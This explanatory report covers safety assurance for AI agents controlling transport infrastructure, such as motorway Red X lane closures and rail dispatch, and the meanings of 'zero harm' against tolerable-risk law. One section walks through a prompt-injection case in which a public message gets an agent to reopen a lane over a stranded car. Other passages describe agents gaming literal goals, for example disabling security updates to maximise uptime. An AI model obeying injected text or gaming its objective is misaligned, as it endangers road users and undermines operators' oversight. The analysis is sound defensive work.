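# Safety assurance for AI agents acting on transport infrastructure, and what a "zero harm" target would require

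## How AI agents act on transport infrastructure

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions through software tools. On a road, railway or air traffic network, those actions can include changing a speed limit, closing a lane or holding a train, and a wrong one can kill people. Safety assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that such a system is safe enough for its job, both before it goes live and throughout its operation. Some transport operators have committed to a stricter target of zero harm, which means that nobody will be killed or injured.

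In 2026, road agencies routinely used AI to detect incidents and forecast traffic. Agents that acted on this information were much rarer, and most publicly documented ones ran in simulators or needed a person's approval before acting.

### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to other components. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, lists external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows alongside the model. An agent also has permissions, which determine which systems it may read and which it may change, and therefore how much damage it can do.

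Between October 2024 and October 2025, Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation in Texas, connected several language-model agents to the traffic management system of a US state. Its engineers gave the model a plain-text description of each tool, including the inputs it takes and the outputs it returns. In a design of this kind, the model reads a request, picks a tool and writes out the call. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result as text, which the model reads before picking the next step. Memory carries facts between steps or days, and planning breaks a large goal into smaller ones.

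A fixed traffic-signal program holds a table of green times for each hour, and an engineer can read the whole table before switching it on. Adaptive signals are more flexible, though their output is still only a set of signal timings. Sensors collect traffic data, and software evaluates the data and updates the timings every few minutes, as OKDIARIO described in its account of a scheme on California's Highway 68.

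Other models only make predictions. Washington State's road agency has one that forecasts free lorry parking up to six hours ahead at 13 sites, with about 88 per cent accuracy, according to NOCoE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations* (2025). (NOCoE is the National Operations Center of Excellence, through which US road agencies share operating practice; TSMO stands for transportation systems management and operations.) A wrong forecast can send a driver to a full lorry park, but it doesn't change any signals.

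People give an AI agent an outcome to achieve, and the agent works out the steps, sometimes badly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require reboots. An agent told to keep lane closures short could meet its target just as literally.

### From radar alert to reopened lane

Such an agent might take over some of the work of running England's motorways. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs them, has turned the hard shoulder of some motorways into a permanent traffic lane. A car that breaks down on one of these motorways may stop in front of moving traffic.

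According to National Highways' *Stopped vehicle detection upgrades*, roadside radar units monitor traffic in both directions and alert a control-room operator when a vehicle stops. The operator checks the cameras and, if the vehicle is there, sets a Red X, the overhead signal that closes a lane. The operator can also lower the speed limits, display a "report of obstruction" warning and send a traffic officer. Once the vehicle has gone and the lane is clear, the operator removes the Red X to reopen the lane.

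The weak points of this chain would also affect an agent. Radar detects a stopped vehicle directly, whereas widely spaced traffic sensors infer it from the disturbance to other traffic, which takes longer and fails when too few vehicles are passing, as CEDR, the association of European road directors, pointed out. The radar missed its performance requirements in 2022 but has since met its targets, according to the regulator's statement in National Highways' *BBC Panorama on smart motorway technology*. An operator has to point the cameras because they do not find incidents by themselves, and some cameras had developed faults, as National Highways acknowledged in *Sunday Telegraph on CCTV cameras*.

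Radar is one of several sources of incident reports. PIARC's *Highway Network Operations*, a guide from the World Road Association, also lists mobile phone calls, emergency telephones, social media, the police and patrol vehicles. The human operator has to reconcile reports that may disagree about the junction, the lane or the direction of travel.

### An invented control-room agent

Suppose, as a running example, that a motorway operator hands part of this work to an AI agent. The agent reads alerts, closes and reopens lanes, sets speed limits, posts messages on roadside signs and sends patrols. The operator instructs it to protect road users and to restore normal traffic as soon as possible.

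At 2:10 a.m. the agent receives a radar alert. It calls up the nearest camera, identifies a dark shape in lane one, sets a Red X and a 40 mph limit on the approach, and sends a patrol. Half an hour later it receives a message that the vehicle is on a recovery truck. The agent checks the camera again and reopens the lane.

Several things can go wrong in that half hour, and each leads to a hazard, a system state that can lead to harm. The simplest hazard is a lane left open, with a vehicle stopped in live traffic and no Red X showing. The agent can create this hazard without issuing a wrong command, just by failing to close the lane. For example, it may dismiss the alert as false because the camera was pointing at the wrong stretch of road.

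The agent can also reopen a lane too early, while a traffic officer is still on foot in it or debris remains on the surface. This could happen if the message about the recovery truck concerned a different breakdown two miles further on. Or it may close the carriageway for good reasons but divert traffic along a route that looks short on the map and runs through floodwater, or let the queue grow back to a bend where drivers arrive at full speed.

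Human operators give all these commands routinely. Whether it is safe to take down a Red X depends on what is in the lane at that moment, and a mistake can be lethal. An engineer checking the agent therefore needs more than a list of bad outputs and must also check whether each output suited the conditions on the road.

### Degrees of authority

How much the agent's mistakes matter depends on what it may do without a person. Four degrees cover the range.

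| Degree of authority | What the agent does about a stopped vehicle |
|---|---|
| Advising | It suggests closing lane one. The operator decides and sets the Red X. |
| Acting after approval | It prepares the Red X, the speed limits and the patrol request. Nothing changes on the road until the operator confirms. |
| Acting alone within limits | It sets the Red X itself, but only on certain roads and for certain kinds of incident, and it may not touch anything else. |
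| Acting alone without fixed limits | It uses any tool it can reach, in any order, for as long as it judges that this serves the goal. |

Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024) use a coarser scale in *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, a white paper for the US Department of Transportation: human operation, mixed automation and full automation. They warn that a mixed system has the hazards of both human operation and automation, plus others that arise from the interaction between the two. But humans and automation can also make up for each other's failures, so they do not conclude that mixed systems are more dangerous overall.

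An agent's degree of autonomy depends on its deployment rather than its model. The same agent could close lanes without approval, because a needless closure mostly causes delays, but need approval to reopen them. An operator can also change the degree of autonomy with a setting, without changing the software that a safety team examined.

In some borderline designs, the screen shows a proposed action and a countdown, and the agent acts unless the operator objects. The operator can veto the action but doesn't have to approve it. For assurance purposes, the agent is acting alone within limits, because the action goes ahead even when nobody is looking.

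### Where operators stood in 2026

On the roads, the live systems were mostly for detection. In Austin, the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) runs software that combines several live data streams and alerts operators at its traffic management centre to likely incidents. TxDOT's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (January 2026) credits the software with significantly shortening notification times for crashes, stalled vehicles and debris. AI signal timing in Lubbock was still a proof of concept, and the plan lists agentic systems among future types of AI that could affect the department. TxDOT requires a person to validate AI outputs before anyone implements them. LTRC, Louisiana's transportation research centre, catalogued more than 60 uses of AI by transport agencies, and its traffic examples are similar: incident detection, signal optimisation and real-time traffic management.

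Transport agencies' plans to use AI advanced faster than their use of it. In June 2025 NOCoE held an online exchange for 43 practitioners from 28 US agencies, and two of the 29 people who answered its opening poll said they were already implementing AI for traffic operations. In May 2026 it brought 20 agencies and national partner organisations to Sacramento. By then, according to NOCoE's *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report* (2026), discussion had moved from whether to use AI to how to fund, procure, govern and staff it. An agency can work on all four questions without having an AI agent that controls any infrastructure. In June 2026 the Federal Highway Administration was setting up a centre to turn "early research" into tools that agencies could trust, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Center of Excellence (AI COE)* (2026).

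Southwest Research Institute's system comes closest to the running example because it can work live and perform actions in a state's traffic management software. The action the institute names is modest, displaying a camera feed. But the same design would also work with a tool that sets road signs, and then only permissions would distinguish a help desk from a control-room agent.

Software acted directly on traffic in at least two places. The Riverside County Transportation Commission launched a "smart freeway" on 1 June on eight miles of Interstate 15 in Temecula, California. Drivers there get speed instructions from an algorithm, according to Carscoops' *An Algorithm Now Tells You How Fast To Drive* (2026). They may also wait up to four minutes to merge, according to TechSpot's *California tests smart freeway that could make drivers wait four minutes* (2026). The project tests automatic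 control on a live road, but neither outlet's headline account describes the system as a language-model agent.

In Beijing, a signal-control "AI agent" was managing Chaoyang Road by August, according to People's Daily Online's *「AI交通警察」が管理する北京の道路で信号待ちが大幅減少* (2026). If the account is accurate, this is a real deployment in which the agent has authority over traffic signals. However, the account comes from state media, and the benefit it advertises is fewer stops at junctions, which improves traffic flow but does not show whether the junctions became safer.

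Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported in October that the US Department of Transportation was introducing an AI-powered air traffic control tool at airports in the Washington area. Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman who had been sceptical, said that a conversation with the head of the Federal Aviation Administration had eased some of his worries. What he was told may be accurate, but outsiders cannot examine a private conversation as they could a published safety argument.

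Optibus, a transit software company, launched an agent in June to support staff with scheduling, driver assignments and "real-time operational decisions", as Haynes (2026) reported in *Optibus Launches AI Agent Designed Specifically for Public Transit Operations*. The launch is evidence of what the company offers, but it doesn't show how much authority any bus operator has given the agent.

Railways had the most ambitious trials. Deutsche Bahn's digital rail programme trained an AI model to dispatch trains using multi-agent reinforcement learning. The software learns from thousands of simulated runs and makes a separate decision for each train in parallel. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) reports results from a simulation of the network around Magdeburg. The model succeeded in every scenario at a single busy station and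 in 94 per cent of wider scenarios, which involved up to 41 trains and in some cases track closures. It computed a schedule in less than 30 seconds, while older methods took over an hour for 35 trains. The agents do not use a language model, and they were not dispatching real trains in these tests.

Sweden's transport administration hosted a larger show in Borlänge on 27 May 2026, with 26 demonstrations from an EU research project. *Real Time Intelligence* (Europe's Rail, 2026) collects the posters. The Austrian railway ÖBB and a software institute resolved conflicts between up to 79 simulated trains in under ten seconds. Their interface shows a dispatcher each conflict with a countdown to automatic resolution. The Italian firm Mermec built a module with two modes. One requires the controller to approve each solution, except in emergencies, and the other runs without human intervention. Its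 developers rated the module at technology readiness level 5, which roughly means that a prototype has worked in a realistic environment but has not yet entered service.

The Spanish firm ENYSE used two large language models, a Solver that proposes how to resolve a conflict and a Critic that challenges the proposal. They produce solutions in under a minute, and a controller has to validate each one. The language models therefore acted only after approval, and the fully automatic mode used Mermec's graph search, which ranks alternative plans by cost.

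A few Borlänge projects had been tried outside the laboratory. On a Czech line, one team exchanged live data between a traffic management system and a driverless train with staff on board. In southern Sweden, a traffic controller used a planning tool in real time. The organisers' summary, Europe's Rail's *Artificial Intelligence and Automation Take Centre Stage at the Real-Time Intelligence Event* (2026), stresses that automation should support railway staff rather than replace them. That is a little at odds with the ÖBB team's stated aim of moving dispatchers from active control to passive supervision.

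Rail results are weaker evidence for motorways. On a modern railway, a separate signalling system keeps trains apart whatever the dispatcher plans, so a poor plan usually just causes delays. The Red X on a motorway is itself the protection, and it works only if drivers notice and obey it.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper of 3 December, argue that AI is entering US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. They cite utilities that began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also expect AI gradually to displace human labour, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. They want remedies now, before changes become too expensive. For transport, the record of 2026 supports their argument better as a forecast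 than as a description, because most operators had yet to give AI control and could still decide what evidence they wanted first.

### The vocabulary of assurance

Risk is the chance of a harm combined with its severity. Some invented figures show how it differs from a hazard. Suppose the control-room agent reopens a lane too early, which is the hazard, once in 10,000 reopenings, and one in 50 of these mistakes ends with a vehicle striking somebody. The chance of a collision per reopening is then 1/10,000 × 1/50, or one in 500,000. A control room that reopens lanes 20,000 times a year should expect the hazard about twice a year, but a collision from this cause only once every 25 years on average. Staff who watched only the casualty figures could go decades without learning that the agent had this fault.

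Yu and colleagues define safety as a determination that a system's risks meet the requirements for how likely harm may be. Under this definition, someone has to set those requirements, and a safe system can still hurt people. Assurance is both justified confidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use and the work that produces that confidence. Yu and colleagues divide this work between design time, when engineers look for hazards in designs, prototypes and test data, and operation time, when engineers look for hazards the earlier work missed.

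Engineers separate two kinds of checking in safety assurance. The first, verification, checks whether the system meets its written requirements. For example, one requirement might be that the agent must never reopen a lane before a traffic officer has reported it clear. If a team runs thousands of simulated incidents, searches the logs and finds no lane reopened without that report, the agent passes.

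Validation checks whether the requirement was the right one. For example, officers might report the lane clear once the vehicle has gone, then walk back along it to collect their cones. The agent would then follow its rule exactly and send traffic at them. Verification could not reveal this because the fault is in the rule, so someone who knows how officers work has to find it.

### Safety, security and text from outside

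In everyday engineering, safety concerns accidents, such as a sensor failing, a rule being wrong or an operator misreading a screen, while security concerns people who gain access or control they should not have. Road operators already need both. Georgia's traffic management centre depends on optical fibre, sensors, video cameras and programmable controllers, and cyber security researchers from Georgia Tech have worked with the state since December 2025 to protect them (gHale, 2026, *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection*).

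With conventional equipment, separate teams can do much of the safety and security work, because an attacker has to break into something and the security team tries to prevent that. An agent that reads outside text weakens this division. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as text in the same input, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. Anyone who can get text into that input can therefore try to steer the model without breaking into anything. Security specialists call this prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the text comes from a source the agent consults, such as a web page.

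The hypothetical agent reads reports from the public. One night it receives a message saying that the vehicle in lane one has gone and that the control room should reopen the lane at once. The sender may be trying to cause a crash, or may be a well-meaning driver describing the wrong junction. In either case, the agent removes the Red X while the stranded car is still in the lane, which creates the same hazard.

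The sender could not have reopened the lane in person, but could use the agent's authority to do it by sending a message. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this a "confused deputy", and note that the resulting logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the action. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, which would exclude motorway lane closures.

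Honest mistakes and attacks also call for different evidence. Engineers can use past reports to estimate how often drivers name the wrong junction, but not to estimate the risk of an attack, because an attacker can look for the one wording that works and send it on the night when it will do the most damage. An agent that handled every honest mistake in a year of trials may still fail on the first message from an attacker.

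## What "zero harm" means, and how it differs from tolerable risk

An organisation that commits to "zero harm" can mean at least five things: an aspiration, an outcome promised by a date, a design principle, a claim that one particular system will hurt nobody, or a policy of tolerating no rule-breaking. A single death can break one of these commitments and leave the others intact. Under most British safety law, the test is instead whether the remaining risk is tolerable, meaning that the cost of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit.

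### Five commitments and one crash

Suppose a car breaks down in lane one and the control-room agent does everything right, setting a Red X within seconds. A drunk driver ignores the Red X, hits the car and kills the woman inside. Whether the motorway operator has failed to keep its word depends on what it promised.

If zero harm is an aspiration, the operator wants fewer people to die each year and hopes that the number will eventually reach zero. A fatal crash is bad news, but the operator can still hold that aspiration, even after a hundred more. It abandons the aspiration only if it stops trying, for example by cancelling its safety programme.

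An operator can instead promise an outcome by a date, such as no deaths or serious injuries on its roads from 2040. A fatal crash in 2041 would then break the promise, even if the driver was drunk and the agent performed perfectly.

As a design principle, zero harm means that engineers expect people to make mistakes and build the road so that those mistakes don't kill. Some drivers will always ignore a Red X, so a crash that results from this exposes a weakness in the design. To follow the principle, the operator must investigate and change something, perhaps the approach speed or the spacing of the emergency areas where drivers can stop, rather than blame the driver and leave the road as it was.

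The agent's supplier might make a narrower promise, that the agent itself will harm nobody. The agent did everything it could in this crash, so the promise was kept. It could be kept even if people died on the motorway every week, as long as the agent didn't cause the deaths. It is often much harder than in this crash to tell what an agent caused.

A policy of no rule-breaking concerns the agent's conduct rather than injuries. For example, a rule might forbid the agent to reopen a lane before a traffic officer reports it clear. If the agent reopens the lane without that report and the lane happens to be empty, nobody is hurt, but the agent has still broken the rule. The agent can also obey every rule and still kill someone, for example if the officer reports the lane clear and then goes back for the cones.

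| Commitment | Drunk driver ignores the Red X and kills someone | Agent reopens an empty lane without the officer's report | Agent follows its rules and an officer dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Outcome by a date | Broken if the date has passed | Intact | Broken if the date has passed |
| Design principle | Intact only if the operator acts on the weakness | Intact only if the operator acts on the weakness | Intact only if the operator acts on the weakness |
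| No harm caused by the agent | Intact | Intact | Broken |
| No rule-breaking by the agent | Intact | Broken | Intact |

An operator that never specifies its commitment can announce an outcome and, after a death, defend an aspiration.

### National Highways' ambition and its targets

National Highways runs the strategic road network, which consists of 4,500 miles of motorways and major A-roads. Its *NH Road Safety Performance Overview 2024* gives the ambition as no one coming to harm on the network. The Department for Transport's *Road Investment Strategy 3* (2026), which sets the company's goals and funding for 2026 to 2031, describes the ambition as no one being killed or seriously injured (KSI). A driver who gets whiplash counts as harmed under the first version but not as a KSI under the second, because British casualty statistics class whiplash as a slight injury.

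The company originally aimed for zero harm by 2040. The government's draft strategy of August 2025 moved the date to 2050. The safety passage of the final strategy, published in March 2026, calls the ambition "long-term" and gives no year.

The binding targets are much less ambitious, and National Highways has struggled to meet them. The government told it to halve the number of people killed or seriously injured on its roads by the end of 2025, from the 2005 to 2009 average. In 2024 the number was 1,931, a cut of 38 per cent, according to the *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) by the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which monitors the company's performance for the government. That was still short of the 40 per cent cut that an earlier strategy had required by the end of 2020.

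ORR's figures also show why it matters whether a target uses a count or a rate. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of people killed or seriously injured (KSIs) rose by 23, or 1 per cent, and traffic grew by about the same percentage. The rate therefore stayed at 19.9 KSIs per billion miles, the equal lowest on record excluding the pandemic year of 2020. Drivers faced the same risk per mile, but the network moved slightly further from zero harm. The long decline in casualties had stalled for three years.

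ORR had anticipated the problem and made National Highways write a recovery plan in March 2024. By March 2026 the company had delivered 41 of the plan's 43 additional actions, but it still missed the target. The trade magazine Highways reported that 1,875 people were killed or seriously injured in 2025, compared with the roughly 1,500 that halving the baseline would have meant. ORR's highways safety adviser, Prentiss Clarke-Jones, said the company's actions had not been sufficient. National Highways pointed to its investment in more than 200 safety schemes and to a substantial rise in traffic in 2025.

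The 2025 figure of 1,875 is a cut of 37.5 per cent, which looks worse than the 38 per cent for 2024, although fewer people were hurt. The percentage is lower because statisticians reduced the baseline from 3,100 to 2,999. Against the old baseline, the cut would have been 39.5 per cent. Some police forces have changed how they record the severity of injuries, and the Department for Transport adjusts the older figures every year to compensate. The apparent fall of 56 people since 2024 may therefore be partly due to the adjustment, and anyone who checks a zero-harm promise over several decades will face the same difficulty many times.

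The new target is a cut of 7.5 per cent by the end of 2031, compared with the average for 2022 to 2024. If the count kept falling by the same number each year, it would reach zero around 2130. To reach zero by 2050, it would have to fall about five times as fast from 2032. Britain's national road safety strategy aims for a much larger cut in KSIs on all roads, of 65 per cent by 2035.

The Department for Transport considers the 7.5 per cent cut challenging because it expects traffic on these roads to grow by 12 per cent by 2035. The department expects National Highways' safety plan, which includes improvements to 18 routes, to deliver a cut of 4 per cent, so the rest has to come from elsewhere. National Highways must show that it has done "all it reasonably can" to achieve the cut, so it could miss the number and still meet the requirement. The regulator, ORR, accepts in its *Annual assessment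 of National Highways' performance* (2026) that the company doesn't directly control everything that affects road safety, and asks it to identify where it has the most influence.

That is fair to a company that can't stop people from driving drunk. It also means that the zero-harm ambition for England's main roads has no date, and that the binding target depends on reasonable effort.

### What the casualty count leaves out

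A count of people killed or seriously injured (KSI) leaves out most of the people who get hurt. Britain had 127,883 road casualties in 2025, of whom 29,918 were KSIs, according to TRL (2026), a transport research organisation. More than three quarters of the casualties had slight injuries. National Highways has to report the total number of people killed or injured on its network and the working time lost to injuries among its staff and contractors, but it has no target for either. These workers include the patrols an agent would send out.

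The count of people killed or seriously injured (KSI) also gives a death the same weight as a serious injury. In 2025 deaths on British roads fell by 4 per cent, while Highways reported a 1.5 per cent rise in the KSI total. Jervis, in *UK’s battle for safer roads is in deadlock*, reports a still higher total of 31,853 for the year to June 2026.

National Highways' target covers only its own roads, so it doesn't count harm that moves to other roads. When the control-room agent closes a carriageway, drivers leave the motorway and pass through towns and villages. If one of them hits a cyclist there, the casualty counts towards the national total but not towards National Highways' figures. This is a real danger because motorways are comparatively safe. The strategic network carries more than a third of England's motor traffic but accounted for only about 6 per cent of people killed or seriously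 injured on Britain's roads in 2025, partly because motorways have no cyclists or pedestrians. The government has asked National Highways to review its diversion routes for unplanned events with local highway authorities, but that commitment has no casualty target.

Casualty counts leave out wrongs that injure nobody, such as incorrect speeding fines. A 2019 upgrade left cameras that enforce variable speed limits on some of National Highways' roads about ten seconds behind the signs, according to Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding*. When the limit rose from 40 to 60 mph, a driver who sped up on seeing the new sign could pass a camera that was still enforcing the old limit.

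The government's *Written statement to Parliament* reports about 2,650 errors since 2021, out of roughly 6 million camera activations, not all of which led to enforcement. Many more drivers, over 36,000, had their speed awareness courses cancelled because the camera results were unreliable, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!*. The terms of reference for the government's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) state that the fault involved 154 cameras on 10 per cent of the strategic network. In November 2026 the roads minister, Justin Madders, said the fault affected cameras on around 0.2 per cent of all roads in England. Both percentages are accurate, since the strategic network is only 2.4 per cent of English roads by length.

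The independent Westall report found that National Highways first heard of the problem in January 2025. The company announced it publicly that December. According to Ames (2026), in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, the review identified ten missed opportunities to bring the problem under control. Ames is a fierce critic of the company, but he quotes the failings from the review itself, including "incorrect assumptions about the cause and scale" and "voices not heard". ORR left the cameras out of its safety assessment for the period, noting that the government was investigating them separately.

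Further tests found another possible fault from the same upgrade, and the Home Office decided to revoke the cameras' type approval, the official certification for enforcement equipment. Without it, the cameras are in effect unusable for catching speeding drivers, according to *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026). Ames points out that these cameras can also enforce the Red X, and that smart motorways depend on drivers obeying both the Red X and speed limits. The fault that led to wrongful fines could therefore also endanger drivers by taking the cameras out of use.

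An AI agent that sets speed limits could also cause false accusations without making a mistake. It might raise the limit at the right moment while a camera it has no information about keeps enforcing the old one, so drivers are wrongly accused of speeding. If an operator wants zero harm to cover false accusations as well as injuries, it has to state this in its commitment and count the two separately.

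### Vision Zero

In October 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the best-known zero-harm policy. Its long-term goal is that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Parliament set no year for reaching the goal, and governments have used interim targets instead.

Claes Tingvall, then director of road safety at the Swedish National Road Administration, and Narelle Haworth set out the reasoning in *Vision Zero* (1999). They base speed limits on how much force the human body can survive in a crash, whereas traditional road safety work blames most crashes on drivers and tries to make them behave better. Under their approach, a road authority that wants faster traffic has to rebuild the road first. They propose long-term limits of 30 km/h where cars can hit pedestrians, 50 km/h where cars can hit each other side-on, 70 km/h where they can meet head-on, and 100 km/h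 or more where neither side-on nor head-on crashes are possible.

Unusually, Vision Zero also makes the people who design and run the road system responsible for its overall safety, though road users must still follow the rules. When users break the rules because they don't know them, can't follow them or don't accept them, the designers must take further steps. The drunk driver who ignores the Red X is still guilty of a crime, but the motorway operator must also ask why his drinking could kill someone in a broken-down car.

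The strongest argument for Vision Zero is that it expects people to make mistakes and asks engineers to design for them. It also gives engineers specific things to build. Sweden converted many wide rural roads to three lanes, with the middle lane alternating between directions and a cable barrier separating the two flows, so that drivers who drifted out of their lane would hit the cable instead of an oncoming vehicle. Arne Carlsson's 2009 evaluation for VTI, the Swedish road research institute, found that this had reduced deaths on those roads by roughly three quarters.

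National figures are less conclusive. Road deaths in Sweden fell by 59 per cent between 1997 and 2019, from 541 to 221. In Britain, which had not made Vision Zero national policy, they fell by 51 per cent, from 3,599 to 1,752. Part of the gap arises because Sweden stopped counting suicides as road deaths in 2010. Cars and emergency medicine improved in both countries. The evidence for particular measures, such as the cable barriers, is therefore stronger than the evidence that adopting a goal of zero saves lives.

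England has borrowed much of this thinking. The Department for Transport's Safe System principles include that people make mistakes, that death and serious injury are unacceptable, and that responsibility is shared. National Highways therefore has a design principle as well as an aspiration, and the principle requires more of it day to day.

By Tingvall and Haworth's reasoning, a control-room agent cannot make a motorway safe on its own. A motorway can have a high speed limit because its layout prevents head-on and side-on crashes. A car stopped in a live lane creates another risk of a fatal crash, and a Red X removes that risk only if every approaching driver obeys it. A better agent would set the Red X sooner, but Vision Zero would also have the operator provide more places to stop out of the traffic, such as the 151 extra emergency areas that National Highways finished building in 2025.

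### Tolerable risk

Most safety regulation requires whoever creates a risk to reduce it to a level that society can tolerate in return for the benefits, rather than to zero. It also sets a test for whether they have done so.

Britain's main test comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers, and other people affected by their work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts had already explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may decline a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

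In the invented control room, the agent is expected to cause one collision every 25 years by reopening a lane too early. Suppose that the collision would kill one person, and that a second camera check before every reopening would prevent it for £200,000 a year, or £5 million per life saved. British transport appraisal values preventing a death at between £2 million and £3 million, so the check would cost about twice its appraised benefit, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under the legal test, the operator would probably still have to add the check, since a factor of two would be hard to call grossly disproportionate. If the check cost £20 million a year, or £500 million per life saved, the operator could lawfully refuse.

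*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, suggests that an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is generally intolerable when an activity imposes it on members of the public, and that a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

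Railways often use a comparison instead. The French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") requires a new transport system to be at least as safe as the existing system it resembles. The European railway standard EN 50126 lists it as one accepted way to judge risk. Because the comparison is overall, the new system may be worse in one respect if it makes up for this in another. Suppose that each year an operator's staff leave a lane open beside a stopped car six times and reopen a lane too early once. An agent that made the first mistake twice and the second three times could pass, if the two mistakes are equally dangerous. To make this comparison, the operator needs to know how often its staff make each mistake, and it may never have counted.

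The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds self-driving vehicles in Great Britain to a higher standard than average human driving. Ministers must draw up safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes the roads safer overall. The average driver's record includes crashes by people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a vehicle could be safer than average and still fall short of the standard. The Act does not cover control rooms, but an equivalent standard for the agent would compare it with a trained operator who is alert and has pointed the camera at the right stretch of road.

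National Highways already tolerates some risk in the equipment such an agent would depend on. Its target is for stopped-vehicle radar to detect at least 80 per cent of stopped vehicles, with an average alert time of no more than 20 seconds. In tests at 25 sites in 2025, the radar detected 85 per cent, in 16.2 seconds on average, according to ORR. A car at 70 mph travels about 500 metres in that time. The radar met both targets overall, though on one stretch of the M1 it had fallen short of the 80 per cent target three years in a row. It still missed about one stopped vehicle in seven, and an agent that relied on radar alone would leave the lanes with those vehicles open, even if it made no mistakes itself.

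The 80 per cent target may be reasonable, since cameras, patrols and phone calls from drivers catch some of the vehicles that the radar misses. But it is a decision about tolerable risk, and the company's ambition is zero harm. The target can be consistent with that ambition if the company plans to improve on it, but not if it accepts 80 per cent permanently.

### Is zero a sensible goal?

In *Arguments Against Vision Zero* (2022), Abebe, Hansson and Edvardsson Björnberg reviewed criticism of Vision Zero in road safety, workplaces and public health. They found 13 main arguments, some moral, some about whether the goal is rational and some about how organisations put it into practice. They judged six useful for a constructive discussion of safety. Hansson and Edvardsson Björnberg had defended Vision Zero before, so they are not neutral, but their review shows that critics object to it for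 quite different reasons.

The most common complaint is that zero is unattainable because some people will always die on the roads, and that it is irrational to pursue a goal nobody can reach. The first claim is probably true of a whole country for the foreseeable future, though smaller places have avoided road deaths for a while, as Helsinki did for twelve months in 2024 and 2025. But more than half of Helsinki's streets have a 30 km/h limit, which isn't practical on a motorway.

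In *Vision Zero – Is it irrational?*, Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) reject the second premise. They argue that people set goals to get closer to what they want, so a rational goal should be precise, open to evaluation, approachable and motivating. A goal is approachable if people can make real progress towards it, even if they never reach it. For example, it is rational for a doctor to try to save every patient, even though some will die.

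Their criteria support Sweden's policy better than England's recent practice. England's goal of eliminating KSIs states a precise outcome, and anyone can check the count. But it no longer has a date, progress towards it has stalled, and staff who have seen the target move from 2040 to 2050 and then to "long-term" may not find it very motivating. The criteria also count against promising an outcome by a date nobody believes in, though attainability matters much less for an aspiration or a design principle.

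The second argument is that each further life saved on the roads costs more than the last, because the cheapest safety measures usually come first. Budgets are limited, so beyond some point further spending on the roads means more deaths in total, because the same money would save more lives in hospitals or on other roads. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, also argued in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999) that a programme expensive enough to reduce national income could itself cause deaths, since poorer societies have higher death rates. His calculations for Norway suggested that an all-out effort to eliminate road deaths might increase total mortality.

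The argument is sound if its premises hold, but countries may be far from the point where it applies. Elvik himself estimated in 2003 that Norway and Sweden could prevent at least half of their road deaths using only measures whose benefits exceeded their costs. A government in that position can pursue both zero deaths and good value for years by starting with the most cost-effective measures. The argument also fails if the money saved on roads would go to something that saves no lives. It is decisive only against the view that no cost could justify leaving a road risk in place.

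In the control room, excessive caution would cause casualties as well as cost money. Suppose the agent holds every closure for an extra half hour to be certain that the lane is clear, and each time 100 drivers leave the motorway and travel ten miles on local roads. Over 20,000 closures a year, this moves 20 million miles of driving. At ORR's rate of 19.9 KSIs per billion miles, that traffic would have produced 0.4 KSIs a year on the motorway. If local roads are three times as dangerous, it produces 1.2. Over 25 years, the extra caution would prevent one collision and add about 20 KSIs. The motorway operator's own figures would still improve, because the added casualties would be counted on local roads.

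Critics of zero-harm programmes in industry make a different complaint, mostly about the policy of no rule-breaking. If every reported incident counts as a failure, people have a reason not to report. Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty compared large British building contractors in *UK construction safety* (2017) and found that serious and fatal accidents appeared slightly more likely on projects with a zero policy than on those without one. There were too few fatal accidents to draw a firm conclusion, and firms that do dangerous work may be more likely to adopt such policies. Still, if a control room punished its staff for every mistake the agent made, they would soon report fewer mistakes.

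Supporters of zero argue on moral grounds that any other target means accepting deaths. If a government aims for 1,500 people killed or seriously injured, it has declared that number acceptable, and no one would volunteer a member of their own family to be among them. Defenders of tolerable risk reply that people often knowingly accept small risks to get to work or visit friends, and that a target for a population doesn't single out any particular person to be harmed. This reply is convincing for drivers, who benefit from the journey, but less so for a traffic officer on foot in lane one, who bears a risk so that other people can get home sooner.

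However, an organisation that sets a target above zero accepts the remaining deaths only if it plans to stop there. Sweden's government aimed for no more than 270 road deaths in 2007, which it missed by about 200, and no more than 220 in 2020, which it met. It regarded neither number as acceptable.

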